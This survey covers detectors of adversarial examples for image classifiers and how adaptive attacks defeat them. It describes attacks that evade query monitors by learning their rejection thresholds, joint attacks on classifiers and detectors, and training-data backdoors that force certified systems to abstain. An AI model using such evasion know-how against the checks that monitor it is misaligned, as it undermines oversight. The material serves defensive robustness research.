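Query monitoring looks for the search that produces an adversarial example. An attacker without access to a model's internals may send it hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector for this in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019):

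1. Convert each submitted picture into a short list of numbers, using a network that gives similar pictures similar lists.
2. Store the list with the user's account.
3. Measure how close each new list is to the most similar earlier ones from the same account.
4. Suspend the account if they are too close on average.

This can't stop a transfer attack that needs no queries, and it is no help to a car that passes an altered sign.

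### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because the inventors had not released their code. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10 photographs at three levels of knowledge:

- With zero knowledge, the attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
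- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but not its weights or exact training data.
- With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights.

They also measured the ℓ2 length of the changes, because a detector that forces attackers to make visible changes is useful even if attackers can still evade it. Several of the detectors rely on principal components, which are patterns ordered from most to least by how much natural pictures vary along them, with very little variation along the last ones.

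| Detector | What it relies on | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Classifier trained to label attacks as a class of their own | Digits: caught 98.5%. Photographs: 70%, with 40% false positives | Every attack worked, with changes 10% larger on digits |
| Separate network | Second network that receives the picture | Digits: caught 98%. Photographs: as above | Every attack worked, with changes 13% larger on digits |
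| Network on inner layers | Second network that receives activations | Photographs: caught 81%, with 28% false positives | Defeated, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
| Components of the picture | Heavy use of the last components | Worked on digits only | Defeated |
| Reduced input | Classifier that receives only the main components | Not tested | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
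| Components of inner layers | Series of checks on activations | 92% false positives on digits, 98% on photographs | Not needed |
| Comparison of sets | Statistical differences between two sets of pictures | Missed sets of 100 digits and 10,000 photographs | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Similarity of activations to those of the class's training pictures | Worked on digits only | Digits: changes 86% larger and starting to show |
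| Dropout | Answers that vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on photographs | 98% of attacks worked; changes 80% larger on digits, and five times as large but invisible on photographs |
| Blur | Classification of a blurred copy | Stopped 80% of attacks that had only just succeeded | Defeated, with changes no larger |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. The original tests had often used weak attacks. The detector network attached to the classifier's inner layers, for example, caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. With perfect knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably only on images of digits.

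Limited knowledge was nearly as useful to the attacker as perfect knowledge. Carlini and Wagner attacked the extra-class detector by training a copy on separate data and attacking the copy. The attack worked on the real detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than an undefended network required. Having 5% of the training data was enough to attack the kernel density detector with no larger changes than before. Keeping a detector's weights secret is therefore weak protection if attackers can find out what type it is.

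Each detector relied on a supposed sign of adversarial inputs, and Carlini and Wagner found that these signs came from the test data or from the particular attacks researchers had used. For example, attacked digits used the last principal components much more than natural digits did, because standard attacks slightly changed the pixels at the border. The digits sit in the middle of their pictures, so those pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the last components consist mostly of them. An attacker can avoid changing the border, and the sign disappeared on CIFAR-10 because photographs have no such border. The kernel density detector failed on photographs because, in 80% of cases, the attacked picture looked more typical of its new class than the original had looked of the correct one.

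Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector that was not completely broken. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, so the attacker needs a change to the input that works for many random choices at once. Finding one is about as hard as making a transfer attack.

### Attacking the classifier and detector together

An adaptive attack treats the classifier and the detector as one system. In general terms, the attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

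size of δ + c × (how far the classifier is from the wrong label + how suspicious the detector is)

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. If the detector is a neural network or another smooth formula, the attacker can follow the gradient of the whole expression, much as in an ordinary attack. Blurring, for example, is mathematically equivalent to adding a layer at the start of the network.

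An adaptive attack can fail because it is poorly designed. The dropout detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack, because the terms in the attack's loss function varied on such different scales that no value of the weighting constant c worked well. They then removed the suspicion score from the loss and searched for an image that the network misclassified under many fixed random dropout settings. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

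Developers have often made that mistake when testing their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences, several of them detectors, even though the developers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves.

Attacks that target a classifier and its detector together often keep pushing on the one they have already fooled, which undoes their progress on the other. Bryniarski and colleagues developed two remedies in 2021, which Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) describe in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. At each step, the selective attack targets only the component that is not yet fooled. The orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other component. The table gives robust accuracy under both attacks for four earlier detectors, with a perturbation budget of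 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | What it relies on | Orthogonal attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | Weaknesses planted in the network as bait for attackers | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DLA | Patterns in the network's activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SID | Differences in how the original and a transformed version of the picture react to changes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ContraNet | Similarity between the picture and one generated from the predicted label | 89.8% | 89.7% |

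Robust accuracy for Trapdoor, DLA and SID stayed between 1.6% and 37.2% even when the detectors could flag half of all harmless pictures. ContraNet did much better, but Lapid and colleagues note that its image generator takes a lot of computation to run and has difficulty with similar classes.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues also broke recent query monitors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). Their attacker first sends test queries to learn how similar two pictures can be before the monitor rejects one, then makes the queries in the real attack just different enough to avoid rejection. This raised attack success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The method depends on noticing rejections, so a service that reviews suspicious accounts without immediately blocking them would give the attacker less information.

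### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose an attacker can use pattern A or pattern B, and the defender can run a detector for only one of them. If the attacker chooses first, the defender runs the matching detector and catches every attack, but if the defender chooses first, the attacker uses the other pattern and is never caught. A defender who chooses at random and keeps the choice secret catches half of the attacks.

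The same is true in general, whatever the detectors and attacks:

min over detectors of [max over attacks of the share missed] ≥ max over attacks of [min over detectors of the share missed]

A proactive detector has to work against an attacker who can study it and adapt, while a reactive detector only has to work against a fixed attack that the defender can respond to. Researchers who train and test a detector on the same attack have tested it only as a reactive detector, because an attacker who can study the detector first can change the attack.

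Lapid and colleagues trained six detector networks on each of three image collections, using a standard attack aimed only at the classifier. All 18 detectors perfectly separated new examples of that attack from ordinary pictures, with an AUC of 1.00. Against selective and orthogonal attacks computed after the detectors were finished, 16 of the 18 had an AUC of 0.05 or less, which means they almost always rated altered pictures as more natural than ordinary ones.

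A reactive detector is still useful when the attack can no longer change, or when the attacker needs more time to change it than the defender needs to update the detector. If a car maker finds a sticker that fools its cameras, it can train a detector on photographs of the sticker and send the update to every car. The stickers already on the road can't change, so the attacker has to design, print and put up new ones. An insurer can likewise search old claims for a newly discovered trick, because the images are already in its files. Many criminals also reuse simple tricks for years, as phishers do. But a reactive detector doesn't protect the first cars that encounter a new sticker, and an attacker who owns one of the cars can test a new pattern against each update before using it.

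### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Lapid and colleagues trained detectors adversarially using a method called RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Each training step computes an orthogonal attack against both the classifier and the current detector, then adjusts the detector to recognise the result. They tested the trained detectors against fresh orthogonal and selective attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The AUC was at least 0.94 in every case, and at most 6% of attacks got past the detectors at a 5% false-positive rate.

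These results are probably too optimistic. When Lapid and colleagues gave the attacker a smaller budget, attacks succeeded more often, up to 17% of the time. An attacker who may make large changes can always choose small ones, so a well-designed attack should never do worse with a larger budget. The attacks at 16/255 must therefore have missed some adversarial examples. The attacks' loss also stopped improving after a few steps, which Lapid and colleagues interpret as a sign of robustness. Gradient masking would produce the same pattern, and ruling it out would take attacks that don't use gradients. The selective attack is also closely related to the orthogonal one used in training.

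### Certified detection

A mathematical guarantee would make the order of moves irrelevant, because it would hold for every attack within the budget. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, published in October. They use the margin, which is the difference between the network's highest score and its second highest. A small change can carry a picture across the boundary into another class, but not far beyond it. If the original picture x has margin q(x), the attacker's picture x̂ has margin q(x̂), and the change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε, then

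q(x̂) ≤ √2 × L × ε − q(x)

L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. The defender doesn't know the original picture, but that picture's margin can't be negative. Flagging every picture whose margin is below √2 × L × ε therefore catches every successful attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.42.

Many harmless pictures also have small margins. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 1, the rule flagged 10.5% of harmless pictures at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95.0% at 1. By the formula, these should be exactly the pictures whose labels can't be certified at that distance, so it is puzzling that a detector based on the same network's certified distances flagged 59.0% at 0.3.

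Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each picture by comparing points around it. The guarantee then holds only where the estimate is high enough. Checking that requires the original picture, so researchers can measure the share of pictures the guarantee covers in an experiment, but a car can't tell whether it covers a particular picture.

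On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the refined version of this detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 29.9% of harmless pictures at ε = 0.1 and 93.6% at ε = 0.5. Adversarial training widens the classifier's margins, and it reduced the share of harmless pictures flagged at ε = 0.5 to 32.2%, while the detector still caught over 99% of attacks. Detection and adversarial training can therefore support each other. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, the detector flagged only 3.6% of harmless pictures at ε = 0.1 and 26.6% at ε = 1, though even ε = 1 is very small for pictures of that size.

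Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. Because the detector flags small margins, the attack looked for inputs that the classifier would get wrong with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, none of these attacks both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% did, or 2.8% with a simpler version of the detector. These percentages are out of all attacks, including those that failed to fool the classifier. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, only 14.1% of attacks fooled the classifier, and the simpler detector missed 12.6% of those. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, the detector flagged almost everything anyway.

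The attack also reduced the certified share on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 from 75.0% to 8.5%, and a more cautious estimate of L raised it to 77.5%. The attack did not target the estimate of L, but an attacker could look for images around which L seems low, which would lower the threshold. Slow detection is another obstacle in a vehicle. The refined detector took 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image on an older graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost six metres in that time.

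### Moving a detector to a new network

Detectors that rely on activations usually stop working when a company replaces its classifier, because the new network's activations mean something different. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the part of the old detector that compares activations from different layers and trains a small component to translate the new network's activations for it. The old network has to keep running alongside the new one.

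Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detectors against four adaptive attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together. The transferred detector had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for one trained from scratch and 0.299 for the old detector without translation. With only 1% of the new training data, training from scratch worked better. At a fixed threshold, the transferred detector was right 70.8% of the time, which is low for a system that would brake or call a person at every alarm.

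The detector's true AUC under attack may be even lower. The crudest attack, which took a single step, reduced the AUC the most, to 0.836, while the 100-step attack left it at 0.912, even though a longer search should do at least as well. The longer attacks may have kept optimizing against the classifier after fooling it, instead of against the detector. The selective and orthogonal attacks solve this problem.

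### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data, such as a kangaroo shown to a network trained only on road vehicles. Many such detectors work with an existing classifier. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 of these against attacks in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* and judged all of them inadequate.

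The tests included only attacks on the classifier, not adaptive attacks on the detectors, which made detection easier. On ImageNet, 12 of the 16 detectors still had an AUC below 0.06 against projected gradient descent. This attack keeps raising the wrong label's score, which probably makes the picture look like an especially clear example of its new class. Two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance did much better, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.9995. The second would have seemed nearly perfect to an engineer who tested only projected gradient descent, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing, against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

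Some new papers still report less testing than that. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) proposes a detector for robots but reports results only for the one-step fast gradient sign method, with no adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner warned in 2017 that most detectors that catch this attack fail against stronger ones.

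## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying correctly under attack?

Detecting an attack is no harder than classifying correctly under attack, because a classifier must give an altered picture the right label, while a system with a detector may also reject the picture. But Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection isn't much easier either. With unlimited computing time, allowing a system to reject pictures at most doubles the size of the changes it can withstand.

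### Counting errors when a system can refuse

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as a single system f that gives each picture either a label or a rejection. For a classifier that always has to answer, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of pictures x, with correct label y, for which

some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y

Here d is the chosen distance, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk. For a system that may reject, a picture counts as an error if

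f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε gets a wrong label

Robust risk with detection counts rejecting an unaltered picture as an error, but not rejecting an altered one. If rejecting unaltered pictures weren't an error, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a system mislabels 4 of 100 unaltered pictures and rejects another 5, and an attacker can alter 11 of the remaining 91 so that the system accepts and mislabels them. Its robust risk with detection is 20%.

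### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's main theorem starts from a system with a certain robust risk with detection at distance ε. From it, one can build a classifier that never rejects and whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is no higher. The classifier works like this:

1. Run the system on the picture. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and return that picture's label.
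3. If there is no such picture, guess.

To see why this works, take a picture x that the system handles robustly. It labels x correctly as y, and it either labels as y or rejects every picture within ε of x. An attacker now changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, the label must be y. If it rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find some other picture x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

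d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and the only label the system gives to inputs that close to x is y. The classifier therefore returns y without being given the picture the attacker started from. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, because the classifier uses the system's label for every ordinary picture the system accepts.

Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three, the receiver gets a mixture and knows that something went wrong, so the code can detect up to two errors. It can correct only one, by taking the majority bit. In Tramèr's analogy, unaltered pictures are the valid messages and the attacker supplies the noise. The search corresponds to minimum distance decoding, which replaces a garbled message with the nearest valid one.

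The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust with detection at ε, by rejecting every picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes a picture x by at most ε to get x̂, and the classifier labels x̂ wrongly. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. That point is also within ε/2 of x̂ and has a different label, so the system rejects x̂.

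The converse construction lowers clean accuracy, because the system also rejects ordinary pictures that lie close to a boundary between classes. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. If no stronger attack exists, the construction would give 73.71% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, but clean accuracy would also fall to 73.71%. Of every 100 ordinary pictures, the system would reject about 20 that the network had labelled correctly.

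### A search that nobody can complete

Neither construction is practical for a deep network. With a CIFAR-10 picture and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. A gradient search might find an accepted picture quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Tramèr argues that the theorem is still informative because the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. Adversarially trained networks also overfit, and they improve greatly when trained with synthetic images, which fits this view.

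Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether slow computation could produce much more robust classifiers, and later work gives some reason to think it could. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can beat every defender who publishes a fixed model. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and their task, unlike image classification, has many correct answers. They also cite experiments in which language models resisted more attacks when they had more time to reason. But in a 2022 comparison of image classifiers by Croce and colleagues, none of the defences that did extra computation on each input improved on fixed ones under adaptive attack.

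### Checking published claims

Reviewers can use the theorem to check quickly whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr imagines two CIFAR-10 defences. The first is a classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. Experts would doubt this result at once, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. The second uses a detector, with a reported robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. By the theorem, this result implies a classifier as good as the first, though it seems less suspicious because people expect detection to be easier.

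Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only error rates, so he used a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − miss rate − error on ordinary pictures

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks at an ℓ2 distance of 4. Its classifier mislabeled 5% of ordinary pictures. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves at least 56%. The true figure could be higher, because a picture is subtracted twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it. The third row of the table shows this detector's result, and the other rows show a selection of the other detectors.

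| Test | Distance ε | Reported accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier then known, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ℓ2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

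The second row is a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues. If its results were right, someone could build a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a more robust classifier than any known, although a few of the gaps were small, such as 43% against 36%. None of the papers mentioned that their results implied a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a mistaken proof, which is that the method seems to yield a much stronger result that the authors never discuss.

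The theorem can't show whether such a detector is a real breakthrough or was only tested against weak attacks. Weak attacks are the more likely explanation, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of the detectors. Even an adaptive attack can be too weak. The paper that introduced the digit detector in the first row did use adaptive attacks, but at a distance of 8.9 an attacker can usually replace the digit with a real example of a different one. No detector could catch that, so a good attack would have reduced the detector's accuracy to the level of guessing.

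Newer results can pass the test. At an ℓ2 distance of 1, the margin-based detector from Zhang and colleagues flagged 26.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, so its accuracy with detection is at most 73.4%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with at most 73.4% accuracy at a distance of 0.5. Randomised smoothing with a denoiser has already reached 74% certified accuracy at that distance, on a small sample, so the detector's results don't require a breakthrough in robust classification.

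### Certified methods come close to the theory

Certified figures make a fairer comparison, because a weak attack can't inflate them. A certified CIFAR-10 system with a detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier that Tramèr compared it with reached 39% at 4/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 32% and 33%. One would expect such results if adding a detector only doubled the distance at which a system could reach a given accuracy.

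The match is suggestive, but the theorem doesn't require it. With unlimited computing, anyone could certify an ordinary network by checking every picture within the budget, so a slow certified classifier far better than today's would not be surprising. Better methods can also change either figure. The certified system in Tramèr's comparison has an extra "abstain" class. A proof succeeds if, for every change within the budget, either the right label or "abstain" scores higher than each wrong label. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) gave the network several abstain classes so that different ones could catch different attacks. The network used only a few of them at first, so they changed the training to spread attacks across them all. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then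 more than 5% higher than with a single abstain class.

Zhang and colleagues say Tramèr's construction takes too much computation to deploy, but their own formula contains the same factor of two. In their formula, the margins of an original picture and a successfully attacked one add up to at most √2 × L × ε, which is also the detector's threshold. If the threshold were half as high, any original picture that passed would have a margin of at least half of √2 × L × ε. A successful attack on it would leave a margin of at most that much, so the detector would still catch it. On their CIFAR-10 network with a known L, this would reduce the share of harmless pictures flagged at ε = 1 from 95.0% to 58.5%. Attacks on those 58.5% could get through, but Tramèr's definition already counts these pictures as errors because the detector rejects them even when unaltered.

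### Stickers and ordinary criminals

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of bytes changed in a file. So, ignoring the computation required, catching every 26-byte attack on Gmail's file sorter would be as hard as identifying files correctly under every 13-byte attack.

Patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker puts a small sticker in one corner of a picture, and the search then changes a patch of the same size in the opposite corner. No single patch of twice the size covers both changes. Even if a detector is guaranteed to catch any one sticker, that guarantee doesn't extend to this picture, so the proof fails. Whether a similar theorem holds for patches is an open question.

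The theorem also assumes that the attacker finds the worst change within the budget. A detector that catches the blurred logos phishers actually use can be valuable without implying anything about robust classification.

### No shortcut, but still useful

The theorem suggests that detection is no shortcut to worst-case robustness. A team that can't build a classifier robust at 4/255 shouldn't expect to build a detector robust at 8/255. Detectors can still be useful, though, because a system that can reject inputs can do better than a classifier at the same distance.

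It is uncertain how much the option to reject inputs helps in practice. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 44.8% when it had to answer and 63.4% when it could reject pictures near a decision boundary. However, in their separate comparison of attacks, an adversarially trained network with rejection reached only 45.8%, which would be almost no gain.

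They also used Tramèr's construction to design a defence. Before answering, it trains on the pictures it has to classify, without their labels, and then rejects those close to a boundary. It reached 73.9% at 8/255, below the 79% ceiling that Tramèr's test implied at the time. This retraining would be feasible for an insurer with a batch of claims, but not for a car approaching a junction.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) presents a practical version of the converse. Its system uses projected gradient descent to search for a nearby picture with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. Under a set of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 56.7% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 50.0% for rejecting pictures on which the same kind of network had low confidence. Both methods rejected about 5% of the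 ordinary pictures that the network classified correctly.

Chen and colleagues dispute Tramèr's definition because it never counts rejecting an altered picture as an error, however small the change. They found a digit classifier that had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 and rejected fewer than 2% of unaltered digits. But an attacker who can't make this classifier give a wrong answer can still almost always make it refuse to answer, because changes of 0.02 or less could make it reject 99.3% of the digits.

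Detection has less of an advantage if rejecting a slightly changed picture counts as an error. Suppose a system has to label a picture correctly after any change of up to 4/255, and may reject it only after larger changes, up to 8/255. In the simplest construction, the system rejects everything within 2/255 of a decision boundary. This requires a classifier that is robust at 6/255, compared with 4/255 under Tramèr's definition. If every rejection counts as an error, the classifier has to be robust at the full 8/255, and detection has no advantage. Chen and colleagues proved that for some data no system can do better than this.

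### Tasks with many right answers

Tramèr's theorem concerns classification, where each picture has one right label. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting a harmful input with mitigating it, which means answering it correctly anyway. They defined both as a contest between an attacker and a defender with limited resources, and let inputs differ from ordinary ones by any amount. They found that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification.

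For generative tasks, where many answers can be correct, detecting an attack can be harder than answering correctly under it. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender can answer correctly under attack but provably can't detect the attack. Their later work with Struss gives one reason why classification is different. If two good classifiers disagree about a picture, at least one must be wrong, so the disagreement is a warning, but two good language models can give different answers to the same question and both be right. The tasks in these proofs are artificial, so the proofs don't show how often real language models face adversarial inputs that they could answer safely but not detect.

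## What happens after an alarm, and when does each defence fit?

An adversarially trained network returns a label for an attacked picture just as it does for any other. If the attack has succeeded, the label is wrong but the output may otherwise look normal, so the car or the clinic's software acts on the wrong label. A detector returns a warning, which can be useful even when nobody knows the right label. But the warning doesn't provide a steering decision or a diagnosis, so its value depends on the fallback.

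Certified defences may or may not raise alarms, depending on how they are used. If engineers compute certificates only before deployment, the network returns labels as usual. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes systems that instead try to certify every answer while they are running and abstain when they can't. An abstention then serves as an alarm to the rest of the system.

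### Stopping, carrying on or asking a person

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state that is harmless without further control. A traditional railway semaphore, for example, returns to "stop" under its own weight if its wire breaks. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level, until it can end the task safely. Airliners have several flight-control computers for this reason.

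The design a car needs depends on where it drives. In a car park, it can usually stop. On a motorway, a car that takes ten seconds to reach the hard shoulder from 100 km/h may travel more than 200 metres on the way, and it needs a way to steer that doesn't rely on the suspect camera image.

Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks by what they sacrifice. Some always give an answer, but usually a worse one, such as a simpler and more robust network or a set of hand-written rules. Others sacrifice availability: a door stays locked, a car stops, or the input waits for a person. For the fallbacks that always answer, their formula, with accuracy as the measure of quality, is

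overall accuracy = (1 − a) × network's accuracy + a × fallback's accuracy

where a is the share of inputs that go to the fallback. If the network is 99% accurate and the backup 90%, overall accuracy is 98.9% when 1% of inputs go to the backup, but only 90.5% when 95% do.

A backup controller can be much less capable than the main one if its job is easier, such as slowing down and keeping to the lane for a few hundred metres, which doesn't require reading signs. But it should not share the main network's weaknesses. The same printed patch might fool a smaller network trained on the same pictures, but it wouldn't affect a rule that uses only radar and wheel speed.

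Human review works well when the task can wait. A doctor who reviews a flagged scan can read it as usual without deciding whether someone has tampered with it, because an invisible change that fools the network doesn't fool the doctor. A driver has much less time. Lorenz and colleagues point out that a person needs at least seconds to classify what a network classifies in milliseconds, and in five seconds a car at 50 km/h travels almost 70 metres.

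### How many false alarms are too many?

A camera that records 30 frames a second records 108,000 an hour. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore raise 1,080 false alarms an hour, and a car that braked for each one would be unusable. If the manufacturer would accept one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, or one in 108 million frames, the false-positive rate would have to be about 9 in a billion, assuming frames are independent. The 1% rate that Carlini and Wagner recommend for comparing detectors is about a million times higher. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets the target would take about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

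Voting over several frames prevents fewer false alarms when the detector's errors persist from one frame to the next. Neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, so an odd shadow that triggers the detector in one will probably trigger it in the next. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of frames and the car reacts only to four flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, the car would have a false alarm about once every 930 hours. If the 1,080 frames flagged each hour instead come in runs of 30, it has 36 false alarms an hour, and the four-frame rule prevents none of them.

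Voting can also hide real attacks. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical attacks often work in some video frames and not in others, and they suggest treating this inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack. A voting rule that ignores isolated flags might discard that sign.

The same false-positive rate can be acceptable in a hospital. Suppose attackers have altered 100 of a million scans, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with 1% false positives. It flags 95 altered scans, misses five, and also flags 9,999 unaltered ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Reviewing all the flagged scans at five minutes each takes about 840 hours. That may be manageable across a million scans, and the only harm to most of the patients whose scans are flagged is a delay.

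A system should refuse to answer more readily when a refusal does little harm compared with a wrong answer. *ATRO* (2020), an early method that combines adversarial training with a reject option, assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection, so the system should reject an input whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. If a missed tumour is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, c is 0.001, and a doctor should see every scan with more than a 0.1% chance of error. If braking hard for no reason is a fifth as bad as misreading a sign, the car should brake only when the chance of error is above 20%. Less harmful responses justify lower thresholds, so a car might ease off the accelerator on weak evidence of an error and brake only on strong evidence.

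### Attackers who want the alarm

Some attackers only need to trigger the alarm. Someone who wants to block a street can do so by making the cars stop, and someone who wants to paralyse an office can flood it with cases to review. Making a system reject an input can also be much easier than causing a particular error. Chen and colleagues, for example, examined a digit classifier that rejected almost any digit after a tiny change.

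Lorenz and colleagues caused abstentions with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a small mark on the input. This requires more access than an ordinary adversarial example, because the attacker has to influence the training data or supply the network. In one version, the attacker enlarged the training set by only 1%, adding marked pictures with random labels, so the network never learned a stable answer for marked pictures.

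On handwritten digits, a network trained for certified robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 still had certificates for 97.2% of ordinary digits, but for only 33.8% of marked ones. Tests on ordinary digits would not have revealed this drop. Across all the experiments, certified robustness on marked inputs fell by up to 95 percentage points, and existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

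At a budget of 0.05, the share of marked digits with certificates hardly fell, from 94.8% to 93.6%. But the five networks trained this way, each for a different budget, labelled only 8.8% of marked digits correctly on average, so most of the certificates at 0.05 must have been for wrong labels.

The damage from extra abstentions grows quickly when the fallback is a person. Suppose a service handles a million inputs a day and a reviewer spends five seconds on each one sent for review. If 1% go to review, two people can do the work in eight-hour shifts. If an attacker raises the share to 95%, the work takes 165 people. Lorenz and colleagues imagine an attacker who hides the mark in a code library that many apps use. The app store's malware scanner then can't certify its answer for any of those apps, and updates wait while staff review them by hand.

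Hand-written rules are also vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes a simulation in which ordinary objects beside the road made the open-source driving software Autoware stop permanently. The fault was in overly cautious planning rules, so neither a robust network nor a better detector would have fixed it. Robustness training adds no new alarm for an attacker to trigger, but an attacker can still cause braking by making the network detect an obstacle that isn't there.

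Two recent failures show what can happen when a whole fleet needs its fallback at once, though neither is known to have involved an attacker. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

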